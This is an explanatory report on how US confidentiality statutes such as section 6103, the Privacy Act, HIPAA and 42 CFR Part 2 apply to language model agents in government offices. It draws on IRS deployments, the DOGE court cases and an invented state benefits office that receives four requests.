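# Building language model agents that obey confidentiality statutes in government

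## Confidential government records and the agents that read them

Governments hold information that most people would not give to a stranger, such as what they earn, what illnesses they have had and who lives in their home. People hand much of it over because the law compels them to, or because they cannot get a benefit otherwise. In return, statutes limit who may look at a record, what officials may use it for and who else may learn what is in it. In the United States, section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code covers tax returns, and other laws cover census answers, benefit files and the records of some medical programmes.

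Government offices have begun to give such records to language model agents. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as database queries, searches and email. An office that builds an agent has to keep it within the statutes that bind the office's staff. This is awkward because legislatures mostly wrote those statutes for human officials, who open one file at a time and can explain why they opened it.

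### How an agent handles a record

Suppose a caseworker asks an agent whether an applicant's income is low enough for a benefit. The request first goes to an ordinary program that surrounds the model. This program combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then passes the whole text to the model.

The model can query a database only by producing a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and what to look up, such as the income records for a certain case number. The surrounding program runs the query and adds the retrieved record to the text the model is working from. The model then produces either another tool call or a draft answer. This loop may run once or dozens of times. When it ends, the program delivers the output, which might be an answer on the caseworker's screen, an email or an entry in another system.

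Copies of the records usually remain after the agent finishes a task. The program logs each step, and this log, which auditors need, may contain the retrieved records word for word. Some agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the program feeds back to the model in later tasks, including tasks about other people. So within minutes, an income figure from one database table can also be in the model's working text, a draft, an email, a log and a memory file.

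The program surrounding the model matters as much to confidentiality as the model does, because it holds the database credentials and determines which records a tool call can fetch.

### Inspection, use and disclosure

A protected record is information about a person or business that a statute forbids officials to inspect, use or disclose except as the statute allows. Inspection is looking at the record, and it can be unlawful even if the official tells nobody, as when a clerk looks up a neighbour's tax return out of curiosity. Use is acting on the record, such as by searching tax data for people to investigate for benefit fraud. Disclosure is making the information known to someone else in any form, including a printout, a remark on the phone or a summary from which someone could work out a protected figure. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the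 Internal Revenue Service (IRS), names all three as separate harms in *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026).

An agent can do all of this within one task. The query fetches the record, the draft relies on it and the email carries it out of the building. A check on outgoing email would catch only the disclosure. (Whether a program's reading counts as inspection when no human opens the file is a harder question, and the answer depends on the wording of the statute.)

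Two rules are common in this area of law. The need-to-know rule allows an official to see a record only if official duties require it. The purpose limitation rule allows an office to use information only for the purpose for which it collected or lawfully obtained it, or for another purpose the law allows. A caseworker who reads the file of an applicant assigned to her can comply with the first rule but still break the second if she uses the file to vet the applicant as a tenant for her cousin's flat.

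An agent has no official duties, so its need to know has to come from the person who made the request and the task that person is doing. The surrounding program must therefore have information about both.

### Contextual integrity

Much of the research that tests whether language models keep information confidential is based on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, rather than on any statute. Helen Nissenbaum, now an information scientist at Cornell Tech, set out an early form of the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that people keep their privacy as long as information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it came from.

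Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that sharing information is not wrong in itself and that there is no presumption in favour of withholding it. This differs from the common idea that privacy means secrecy. On her account, tenants who show landlords their finances and citizens who report their earnings to the IRS give up no privacy, because these flows of information are appropriate. An agent can therefore err by withholding information as well as by disclosing it. If it refuses to tell a caseworker what she is entitled to know, it protects nobody and fails at its job.

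The theory describes an information flow using five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which the sender passes it on, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. In slides from 2013, Nissenbaum gives consent, confidentiality and a warrant as examples of such conditions and says the list of possible conditions is indefinitely long.

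*Privacy*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives an everyday example. A patient often won't mind if her doctor passes her file to a second doctor, but she would be upset if her doctor sold it to a marketing company. The sender, the subject and the type of information are the same in both cases, but the recipient changes, and the condition for sharing the file changes from treatment in confidence to sale. The condition can also change alone. If the second doctor asks for the file because the patient has moved in next door, every other part of the information flow stays the same, but most people would object.

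This is why Nissenbaum insists that a judgement about privacy needs all five parts. She gives the example of court records, which anyone could read at the courthouse before courts put them online. Defenders of the change said the records were already public, but critics can show what changed by comparing the five parts before and after.

In the theory, a norm may be explicit or implicit and may or may not have the force of law, so a confidentiality statute can be read as a set of unusually explicit norms. Need-to-know rules fit the five-part description fairly well because they mostly restrict who receives the information. Purpose limitation fits less well, because the description covers the passing of information from one party to another, while a statute also governs what the recipient does with it afterward. The permitted purpose can be written into the condition on the flow, but someone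 must later check that the recipient kept to it. A flow that ordinary people find acceptable can still be illegal. Someone who builds an agent for a government office therefore has to start from the statute, and can use the five parts to write down its rules.

### Agents at the IRS

The IRS is the best-documented case of a US agency deploying agents in offices that handle protected records. In November 2025, Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* reported that the agency was using agents for the first time. It was rolling out Agentforce, made by the software company Salesforce, to search and to summarise cases in the Office of Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate Service and the Office of Appeals. A Salesforce executive said that the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money. Those limits address wrong decisions and payments but do little for confidentiality, because an agent that only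 searches and summarises still has to read the files.

A year later, on 13 November 2026, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reported on a pilot of an AI agent that Jim Clifford, an official in the IRS's Taxpayer Service Division, had described at a conference that day. Machine-learning models already flag unusual tax returns, and the IRS sorts these and compares them with other data to judge the risk of fraud or identity theft. The agent would then organise the correspondence with the taxpayer, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sends in, "build a case, and hand it off to an employee" who is ready to decide. Clifford said that people would still make the judgements. He gave no date for deployment, but expects the tool to spread to other parts of the IRS if it succeeds.

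In Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), Kerry Thornhill points out that the news report leaves open whether the employee will get the taxpayer's original pages or only the summary at the handover, and whether the IRS keeps the summary and its inputs. Thornhill is concerned with fairness to the taxpayer, but the same facts matter for confidentiality. An auditor cannot tell which records the agent read if the IRS keeps no inputs, but keeping all of them creates another store of tax data to guard.

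Clifford also told the conference that he would like to share more data with other agencies. He thinks the technology to do this safely exists and that the obstacles are legislation and regulation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of these, 59 served operational efficiency, 43 tax compliance and fraud detection, and 24 services to taxpayers. The count covers AI of every kind, and most of the uses are not agents. Some of the growth reflects late record-keeping, since 43 uses that began before August 2022 entered the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. Still, 84 of the 126 began between June 2022 and June 2025, and 77 were still in development. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that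 the IRS had hundreds of uses by September 2026 and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

It is hard to tell how many of these are agents. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* found 61 IRS uses of AI in the Treasury's public list. The list labelled only two as agentic, one for checking cloud infrastructure code and one for routing scanned mail, and the IRS had deployed neither. This seems inconsistent with the Agentforce rollout, possibly because agencies may leave some common commercial products and sensitive uses off the public list. The internal inventory is also incomplete. GAO found that it omitted several AI tools that officials said were contracted to help build criminal cases. These gaps matter because reviewers cannot check an agent against section 6103 unless they know the agent exists.

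Documentation is sparse even for the AI uses that the IRS tracks. Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that TIGTA examined five and found no testing documents for four. Five is a small sample, and managers said that staff had checked the data but had not documented the checks. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact uses it had already deployed.

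But the agency is under strong pressure to continue. It lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025, and *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported in October 2026 that headcount had barely recovered.

### An invented benefits office

TIGTA identified 1,124 agreements under which organisations outside the IRS receive federal tax information. This term covers the tax returns and return information that section 6103 protects, including copies held by other agencies. Every state and territory has at least one agreement, and the IRS could not readily produce a full list of them. Most of the agreements help state and local governments administer their own taxes, but some support decisions about benefits or student aid. So the people who have to make sure an agent complies with section 6103 may well work in a state office that has no other connection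 with tax.

From here on, the example is an invented state benefits office in the United States. It holds 200,000 case files and employs 100 caseworkers, each with 60 open cases. At any time, 6,000 files are open, or 3% of the total, and each caseworker has a work-related reason to read 0.03% of all files. The office's agent could in principle query every file. It produces 5,000 outputs a day, about 50 for each caseworker. If one output in a thousand contained information the recipient should not have, the office would make five unlawful disclosures a day.

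One applicant's file holds four items:

- her own statement, which she gave to the office when she applied;
- a figure of $1,840 in bank interest, which the IRS reported to the office;
- a record from a federally assisted substance-use treatment programme;
- her home address, which the state keeps secret for her safety.

Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, a guide to Nissenbaum's theory, recommends identifying the social context before describing any information flow. That is difficult here because the database shows the four items as fields on one screen, although they come from different contexts: a benefit claim, the tax system, medical treatment and an effort to keep someone safe. Each item is subject to its own rules.

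Four requests reach the agent. In each the office is the sender, and the other parts of the flow look like this:

| Request | Recipient | Subject | Information | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Does she qualify? | Her caseworker | The applicant | Eligibility, and whatever bears on it | The case is assigned to this caseworker |
| B. What is happening with her case? | A colleague not assigned to it | The applicant | Potentially the whole file | None stated |
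| C. What is her income? | A housing authority | The applicant | Income | None stated beyond the request |
| D. How much interest income is there in each district? | A manager | Every applicant with interest income | Totals by district | Management of the office |

The agent can fetch all four items for Request A with one query, but answering the question may not need the treatment record or the address. The request otherwise looks routine, since the caseworker is assigned to the case and the office's job is to decide eligibility.

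The colleague in request B may be covering for a caseworker who is off sick, or he may be the person the applicant is hiding from, and he could type the same words in either case.

The housing authority in request C is another public body, and it may have a good reason to ask. But the file contains income information from both the applicant's statement and the IRS report. If the agent adds the two amounts together, the housing authority gets one number, with no sign that part of it is tax data.

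Request D does not name anyone, but to answer it the agent has to go through tax data in thousands of files that the manager has no case-related reason to open. Some districts are also small enough that a total could reveal one person's income. If the applicant is the only person in her district with any interest income, the district's total is her own $1,840.

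## What confidentiality statutes allow and forbid

No single law governs all four of the benefits office's requests, because the United States has no general confidentiality statute. Congress protected tax returns, census answers, medical records and ordinary government files in separate laws, and each law binds different people. Most of these laws start with a broad prohibition and then list exceptions, so an official who wants to look at a record or pass it on has to find an exception that fits.

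### The Privacy Act

The U.S. Code's *Privacy Act of 1974* covers more kinds of federal files than any of the other statutes. It protects US citizens and permanent residents, and it defines a record as any item of information about one of them that an agency maintains. An agency may not disclose a record to any person or other agency without the written consent of the person it concerns, unless an exception applies.

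According to the text published by the Justice Department, the first exception, the need-to-know rule, lets an agency disclose a record to its own officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". So even showing a file to a colleague counts as a disclosure under this Act and needs a justification.

Another exception, for "routine use", lets an agency send records outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected them, provided it has announced that use in the *Federal Register*. This is the Act's version of purpose limitation. A separate provision lets an agency keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or executive order requires it to carry out. If an agent writes notes about applicants into its memory, those notes probably have to meet the same standard.

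The disclosure rule applies only to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. Courts ask whether the agency retrieves information that way in practice, according to the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's guide, *Privacy Act Overview* (2025). A folder of scanned letters that staff used to browse by date may unexpectedly become a system of records once they routinely ask an agent for everything about a named person. The agency must publish a notice before it starts retrieving the letters this way.

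Criminal penalties under the Act are light. An official who wilfully makes a forbidden disclosure commits a misdemeanour and faces a fine of up to $5,000. The Act's disclosure rules don't bind state agencies, so the invented benefits office must follow its state's privacy law, the federal rules for the programme it runs, and the statutes that still apply to particular kinds of data after the office receives them.

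### Federal tax information

Section 6103 of the U.S. tax code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, forbids disclosure by federal employees, by state employees who gained access to the information under the section, and by staff of local agencies that run certain benefit programmes. The ban still applies after they leave the job.

"Return information" includes a taxpayer's identity, the nature, source or amount of her income, and whether the IRS is examining her return. It also includes any other data that the IRS received, recorded, prepared or collected in working out what someone may owe. Whether a figure is return information therefore depends on where it came from. If the applicant tells the office that her bank paid her $1,840 in interest, her statement is not return information, but the same figure from the IRS is. In Publication 1075, its guidance for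 agencies that receive tax data, the IRS accepts that a figure from the taxpayer or a third party falls outside the section, as long as the office replaces the IRS figure with it.

Any examination of return information counts as inspection. The statute has no exemption for facts that are already public, although the IRS notes in its internal manual that judges have created one for matters such as court cases. Redacted or masked tax data is still return information unless it is in a form that cannot identify a taxpayer, directly or indirectly.

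Most exceptions specify both a recipient and a purpose. Treasury staff may inspect tax returns if their official duties require it for tax administration, a rule that combines need to know with purpose limitation. Investigators of most non-tax crimes need a judge's order to see a return. Even the President must personally sign a request that names the taxpayer and gives a specific reason.

Subsection (l)(7) is the exception that matters to the benefits office. On written request, the Social Security Administration must give benefit agencies information from tax returns about wages, self-employment earnings and retirement income, and the IRS must give them information about unearned income, such as bank interest. The programmes covered include food assistance, Medicaid, unemployment compensation and cash assistance for families. The agencies may have the information only for deciding whether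 someone is eligible or how much she should receive, and only to the extent necessary for that.

Subsection (p)(4) requires the receiving agency to keep a record of its requests, store the data securely, report to the IRS on its safeguards, and return or destroy the data when it has finished. The agency must also restrict access to people whose duties require it and who may lawfully receive the information. The IRS can stop sharing data with an agency that fails to meet these requirements.

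Separate provisions punish disclosing and looking:

- Section 7213, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Unauthorized disclosure of information*, makes wilful disclosure a crime for federal employees, contractors and former staff, and extends to state employees who hold tax data. It is a felony, with up to five years in prison.
- Section 7213A makes wilful inspection a crime even if the person tells nobody. PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §7213A* gives the maximum as a $1,000 fine and a year in prison, and a convicted federal employee must also lose the job.
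- Section 7431 lets the taxpayer sue over a knowing or negligent inspection or disclosure. She can recover $1,000 for each act or her actual losses, whichever is greater, and punitive damages if the act was wilful or grossly negligent.

Congress made unauthorised inspection of tax records an offence in 1997 through the Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act. The IRS manual's chapter on unauthorised access (IRS, 2026) also treats attempted access as a violation. It distinguishes both from inadvertent access, such as opening the wrong account through a typing error. The IRS must notify a taxpayer when prosecutors charge someone with unlawfully inspecting her records, or when the agency proposes to discipline an employee for doing so.

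For an office with an agent, the civil provision is probably the bigger worry. The crimes require wilfulness, which a badly designed query is unlikely to show, while the civil provision requires only negligence, which is easier to prove. At five unlawful disclosures of tax data a day, the minimum damages would be $5,000 a day, or $1.25 million over 250 working days. The taxpayer would sue the state worker personally, since the United States is liable only for its own employees. A good-faith but mistaken reading of section 6103 is a defence.

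### Census answers and health records

Census law has the simplest rule. Section 9 of Title 13 forbids the Census Bureau to use answers for anything except statistics, to publish anything that would identify a person or business, or to let anyone except sworn staff examine an individual return. The law makes no general exception for other agencies, even those with a good reason. An employee who discloses protected answers faces up to five years in prison. A benefits office should never hold individual census answers, so if its agent finds some, a mistake or violation has already occurred.

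The privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, cover health plans, most health-care providers and the companies that handle records for them. A state Medicaid agency counts as a health plan, but many benefits offices aren't covered. A covered organisation must make reasonable efforts to limit what it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum necessary for the purpose. In practice, it decides which roles need access and which categories of information each role needs. The minimum-necessary rule is more specific than a need-to-know rule because it limits which parts of a record a person may see, as well as who may see the record. It doesn't apply when a provider requests records to treat a patient, or when patients request their own.

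42 CFR Part 2 sets stricter rules for federally assisted programmes that treat substance-use disorders. Congress wanted people to seek treatment without fear that the record would be used against them. A programme generally needs the patient's written consent, which must state who will receive the information and why, and it may disclose only what that purpose requires. Since 2024 a patient has been able to give one consent for all future treatment, payment and health-care operations, but these do not include deciding a claim for food assistance. The restrictions can still apply after the record is shared. They cover any information that would identify someone as having had such a disorder, so even confirming that a patient attended the clinic would be a disclosure.

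### Comparisons with other countries

In the United Kingdom, section 18 of the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 forbids officials of the tax authority, HMRC, from disclosing information it holds in connection with its functions, apart from listed exceptions. Section 17, however, lets HMRC use information it acquired for one function in any of its others. One exception to section 18 allows disclosures made for the purposes of an HMRC function. In the *Ingenious Media* case in 2016, HMRC relied on that exception to defend an official who had briefed journalists about a promoter of film investment schemes. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and read the exception narrowly, because otherwise HMRC could have disclosed almost anything it thought useful.

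Under the purpose limitation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it further in a way incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the context of collection, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Consent or a suitable statute can authorise a new purpose without this test. Looking at a record counts as processing, so it needs a legal basis.

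Australia's Taxation Administration Act 1953 makes it an offence for a tax officer to record or disclose protected information unless an exception applies, such as performing official duties. Unauthorised access to tax records is a separate offence. The ban on recording is unusual, and it matters for agents because they copy whatever they read.

| Law | Who may look | For what purpose | Who may be told | Is looking alone an offence? | Derived data |
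| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy Act | Agency staff who need the record for their duties | Those duties, or a compatible routine use | The person, and recipients under a listed exception | Not usually, but obtaining a record by false pretences is | Covered if it identifies her and the agency retrieves it by identifier |
| Section 6103 | People the section names, if their duties require it | The one stated in the exception | The taxpayer, and recipients the section names | Yes, if wilful | Protected until it cannot identify a taxpayer |
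| Title 13, section 9 | Sworn census staff | Statistics only | Almost nobody, in identifiable form | No; the offence is disclosure | Publishable if it identifies no person or business |
| HIPAA | Staff whose role requires it | Treatment, payment and other listed purposes | The patient, and permitted recipients | Yes, for knowingly obtaining records in breach | Protected until de-identified |
| 42 CFR Part 2 | The programme, and recipients under consent or an exception | The purpose in the consent or exception | Those the consent or exception covers | Yes, as under HIPAA | Protected while it links a person to treatment |
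| UK 2005 Act | HMRC officials | Any HMRC function | Recipients under a listed exception | Not under this Act; data protection law may apply | Disclosure is a crime only if the person's identity can be deduced |
| GDPR | Staff acting for the organisation | The original purpose or a compatible one | Recipients with a legal basis | No crime in the GDPR itself, but it can be a breach | Covered while the person is identifiable |
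| Australian tax law | Tax officers | Official duties and listed purposes | Recipients under a listed exception | Yes | Protected while it could reasonably identify the taxpayer |

### Need to know and purpose limitation are separate tests

The caseworker who vets a tenant for her cousin breaks purpose limitation for private ends, but an official can also break it while trying to do the government's work. Suppose a caseworker reads the $1,840 figure to decide an applicant's claim, notices that the applicant owes child support, and sends the figure to the state's child-support office. The caseworker has broken the law, because the benefits office received the figure only to decide benefits. She was entitled to read it but not to share it for this purpose, even though Section 6103 has an exception under which the child-support office can obtain tax data for itself.

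Conversely, a caseworker can use data for the right purpose without having an assignment that gives her a reason to see it, for example when she checks the eligibility of someone on another caseworker's list.

The IRS interprets the need requirement generously for its own staff. Its manual defines "necessary" as "proper and helpful" in obtaining the information the official seeks, rather than essential or indispensable. The test is whether the official needs the information to do the job properly or efficiently. This is sensible, since few records are indispensable and a stricter test would stop staff from checking most of them. But an agent could use the same test to justify reading almost any extra field, because it might help the model produce a better answer.

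The manual is more definite about when a need for access ends. Staff who change roles may open only the records they need in the new one, even if their old access still works. If a search displays a sensitive file unrelated to their duties, they must not read it and must report what happened. They cannot excuse reading it by saying the computer allowed access. An agent's searches will regularly return such files, and an ordinary agent reads everything its searches return.

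A state lawyer could reasonably hesitate to rely on the manual, which is one agency's guidance to its own employees. Subsection (l)(7) limits benefit agencies to what is necessary for deciding eligibility or benefit amounts, and a court might read that limit more strictly than the manual's interpretation.

### The DOGE cases

American courts have recently considered need to know on a much larger scale. On 20 January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise government technology and told agencies to give its staff full access to unclassified records, as far as the law allowed. Unions sued several agencies, and most of the cases depended on whether DOGE staff counted under the Privacy Act as agency employees with a need for the records.

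The government's best result on this point was the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's decision in *American Federation of Teachers v. Scott Bessent* (2025). The case concerned access by Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) staff to records at the Treasury, the Department of Education and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, which had first blocked the access, said the records included incomes, family members' financial details and federal tax information. According to Education Week (2025), the appeal panel reasoned that DOGE staff had a "broad and open-ended duty" to improve the agencies and would be "hard-pressed to know what needs improvement" without access. On this view, staff who are given a broad enough task can need all the records it might involve.

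In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), in a case against the Departments of Labor and of Health and Human Services (HHS), Judge John Bates examined the departments' claim that DOGE staff needed access to look for waste, fraud and abuse. He noted that HHS had opened 13 sensitive systems before any executive order gave DOGE staff that job. The first such order, on 26 February 2025, covered contracts and discretionary grants, yet HHS then opened a database of Medicare patients' diagnoses and clinical notes. A broader order in March did create a need to audit systems for fraud, but Bates wrote that it did not give DOGE staff "carte blanche" to open them for other reasons. The Department of Labor had not asked DOGE staff why they needed access to various systems.

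Bates did not find that the departments had broken the law. He refused both sides summary judgment (a ruling without trial) on the access claims, because the departments might still show that the access served software modernisation. He also left open whether DOGE staff were employees of the departments. Courts decide that by looking at who supervises a person in practice, and one DOGE staff member held eight appointments at once.

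The clearest ruling against the government came on 20 October 2026, in a case about DOGE's access to OPM's records on tens of millions of current, former and would-be federal workers. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reported that Judge Denise Cote found no credible reason for the access. OPM had modernised its systems before without opening personal information to the people doing the work, and could not explain why this time was different. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, writes that OPM broke both the disclosure rule and the duty to keep records secure. Trujillo is one of the workers' lawyers, but FedScoop's account agrees that OPM broke the law and ignored cybersecurity practices. FedScoop also reports that the government's lawyers sought to have the case dismissed, arguing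 that no remaining DOGE staff had access to the personal information, that DOGE had expired and that OPM had new procedures. Rogelberg (2026), in *Judge*, quotes Cote's remark that they "barely defend" the original access.

Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. In their motion, the workers' lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) asked her to forbid OPM from using a "need to be prepared" for future events as a reason to give records to staff. Her decision will matter for agents because an agent with permanent database credentials has access before anyone gives it a task.

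In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit lifted an injunction limiting DOGE's access to Social Security data. According to MeriTalk, the injunction had allowed access only to anonymised data, handled by trained and vetted staff. The unions lost because they had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without early relief, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The court ruled against them even though the government had conceded in a filing three months earlier that DOGE associates may have improperly accessed sensitive data, as reported in Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026).

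But a majority of the judges agreed that unauthorised access is a real injury even if nobody misuses the data or passes it on. They imagined a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor, who reads it. The court said it matters a great deal which employee sees the records, rejecting the government's argument that it makes no difference. In reaching this conclusion, the court overruled the 2025 panel's view that the unions probably had no right to sue and rejected the panel's method of estimating a plaintiff's chances by multiplying probabilities, but neither point concerned the meaning of "need".

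Courts have not settled whether an open-ended duty creates an open-ended need. The Fourth Circuit panel was only predicting who would win, and the two district court rulings do not bind other courts. The dispute makes no difference to an ordinary caseworker, who has 60 assigned cases and no general duty to improve the office. It would matter a lot for an agent told to search all 200,000 files for ways to save money. The safest course is to write down the task before opening the records and to ask whether it needs identifiable data at all. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE’s Grab for Individual Taxpayer Data Risks Eroding Privacy* (2025), a column by the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey, argues that signs of systemic fraud would show up in aggregate data, without individual returns.

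Judges also disagree about whether anyone can sue to stop an unlawful disclosure before it happens. The Privacy Act lets courts award damages and order an agency to correct or release a record, but it doesn't mention orders to prevent future disclosures. Bates held that the general law on challenging agency decisions allows such orders, which the 2025 panel had doubted.

### Duties to disclose

Confidentiality statutes also give people rights to information, and an agent that refuses every request would violate those provisions. Under the Privacy Act, a person can see and copy her own record, ask the agency to correct it, and get an account of the date, nature and purpose of most outside disclosures. She doesn't have to say why she wants access, as Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto note. HIPAA and the GDPR give people similar rights to their own data, and section 6103 lets a taxpayer obtain her own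 return.

Federal law requires agencies in the main benefit programmes to verify income data from computer matches independently before using it to cut or deny a benefit. They must also tell the applicant what they found and let her contest it. If she appeals, she can normally examine the documents the agency relied on, although it may withhold some details, such as an informant's name. An agent that refused to discuss the $1,840 with the applicant, on the ground that it was tax data, would be withholding a figure she has a right to challenge.

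Some laws require agencies to disclose records to other institutions. The IRS must answer a proper written request from an eligible benefit agency, and must provide returns to the tax committees of Congress when their chairmen ask in writing. Freedom of information laws also generally require agencies to release government records, but exemptions normally cover protected records about other people.

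### What the office may answer

Assume that the benefit is food assistance, one of the programmes listed in subsection (l)(7). Assume also that the office obtained the treatment record with the applicant's consent. (Whether the agent itself counts as someone who inspects or receives a record is left for the next section.)

Request A, from the applicant's own caseworker, is lawful. The caseworker may see the applicant's statement and the $1,840, because the IRS supplied that figure for deciding eligibility. She shouldn't see the home address if the office can establish state residency without it. The treatment record may bear on the claim, because regular participation in a treatment programme can exempt someone from the general work requirements for food assistance. If the applicant consented to the record's use for that purpose, the caseworker may read the part that confirms participation.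 Lawyers could differ over whether she may open the record just to find out if it's relevant. The "proper and helpful' reading of need supports letting her open it, but Part 2's limit on disclosing more than the purpose requires supports keeping it closed.

The colleague in request B has shown no need to know, so the office should refuse him for now. If he is covering for an absent caseworker, a supervisor can assign him the case, which would put him in the same position as the caseworker in request A. Without an assignment, deliberately opening the tax data could be a crime under section 7213A. Whether the office may tell him just the status of the claim, such as "awaiting documents", is debatable. Federal food-assistance rules let the office share applicants' information with people directly connected with running the programme, and a lawyer might argue that this includes every caseworker.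 The opposing argument is that a claimant in hiding is at risk if the person she is hiding from learns even that she has a claim in this office. State law on protected addresses may settle the question.

For request C, the office has to treat the two income figures separately. It can probably share the applicant's own statement, because the food-assistance rules also allow disclosure to people who run other federal assistance programmes. It may not share the $1,840 figure from the IRS. Subsection (l)(7) allows disclosure for federal housing assistance, but only to staff of the federal housing department and only on a written request from its secretary, so it doesn't cover a local housing authority. Sharing only the total doesn't help, because an authority that already has the applicant's statement could subtract that amount to get the IRS figure. Lawyers might disagree about whether the applicant's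 consent would allow the office to release the IRS figure, since the consent provision in section 6103 is addressed to the IRS. It would be simpler for the housing authority to ask her for a bank statement.

Request D raises the question of whether anyone may search the tax data at all. The office received the data to decide individual claims, not to give a manager district totals. Section 6103 allows statistical use by a few federal bodies, such as the Census Bureau, but not by state benefits offices. The manager's lawyer could point out that a finished total for a large district identifies nobody and so isn't return information, but someone has to use protected records to produce it. The lawyer might also argue that checking patterns across districts helps the office pay correct amounts, which is a better argument if the manager is looking for payment errors and a poor one if she is preparing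 a budget. Neither argument would justify releasing the total for the district where the applicant is the only person with interest income. The manager could avoid using the tax data by asking for totals based on what applicants reported themselves, though the total for that one district would still reveal the applicant's income.

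## Deciding whether an agent may be given the records

Those answers assume that a human official reads the file. When an agent reads it, the office also has to decide whether passing a record to a model counts as inspection or disclosure, and who has inspected or received it. The statutes don't mention language models, and no US court appears to have ruled on the question.

### Who inspects or receives the record

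One view is that the agent is a tool of the official who uses it, like a spreadsheet. Nobody thinks that a database inspects the tax returns stored in it. The wording of section 6103 supports this view. Disclosure means making return information known to a person, and the tax code's definition of a person lists individuals, companies and other organisations, but not software. The caseworker who asks the question would then be inspecting whatever the agent opens. That could make her responsible for more than she realises, because an agent, unlike a spreadsheet, chooses which files to open. If she asks about one applicant and the agent searches by surname and reads eleven files, she has arguably caused ten inspections that her duties did not require. They are unlikely to be crimes, since she didn't intend them, but the ten taxpayers might have a claim for negligence.

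Another view is that officials should treat the agent like another person. This is stricter, because a caseworker who is allowed to read a whole file may have no reason to give all of it to a colleague who is checking one figure. But nobody can prosecute or sue an agent, and the exceptions in section 6103 do not name software as a permitted recipient. This view can therefore be a useful rule of conduct, but it can't give the office legal authority it otherwise lacks.

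A third view is that the real recipient is the vendor. Many offices will rent a model instead of running one themselves, and each request then sends a copy of the record to a company's computers. The company is a person under the tax code, but it could argue that it has learned nothing if none of its employees looks at the text. This argument is reasonable if the system prevents employees from seeing the text, but weak if the company stores customers' requests and has staff review some of them for misuse.

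| View of the agent | Hosting | Retention | Training on the records | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The official's tool | Any system that outsiders can't read | Copies are the office's own records | A new use, which needs its own legal purpose | Ordinary software terms, plus security |
| Treated like a person | Any approved system, but the agent gets only what the task needs | The agent keeps nothing from one case for use in another | Ruled out unless the agent needs the records for an authorised purpose | Limits on reuse and onward sharing |
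| A channel to the vendor | The office's own computers, or a vendor the statute allows | The vendor deletes the text when the task ends | Ruled out unless the statute allows the vendor this use | The contractor terms that the statute requires |

While the law is unsettled, the safest course for an office is to combine these views by holding the caseworker responsible for what the agent opens, giving the agent only the records the task needs, and treating the vendor as a recipient of those records.

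Section 6103(n) allows disclosure of tax data to contractors that process, store or transmit it, or provide other services, as far as tax administration requires. It could cover a vendor that hosts a model for the IRS, but not one working for the benefits office, because deciding food assistance claims isn't tax administration. The office's authority to hold the $1,840 figure comes from subsection (l)(7), which names agencies but not their contractors, and the IRS has interpreted it in guidance as excluding contractors.

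The other provision, section 552a(m) of the Privacy Act, applies when a federal agency hires a contractor to operate a system of records. The agency must apply the Act's requirements to that system, and the contractor's staff can face the Act's criminal penalties. Section 552a(m) does not authorise the agency to share the records, so agencies usually announce a routine use that covers contractors. A vendor that runs a model over text and keeps nothing may not be operating a system of records, so an agency would do better to write the same duties into the contract than to rely on the statute.

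### The IRS's rules for its own staff

The IRS's *10.5.1 Privacy Policy* (2026), a chapter of its manual dated 9 October, is the most detailed official position and combines all three views. It lists "artificial intelligence (AI) workers" among IRS personnel, alongside employees, contractors and bots. A note says that such software may be unable to follow privacy policy and makes the people who use it responsible, although the privacy controls still apply to the software. This definition of "personnel" can't apply literally throughout the chapter, because the chapter also requires authorised personnel to complete training and background investigations before they see sensitive data.

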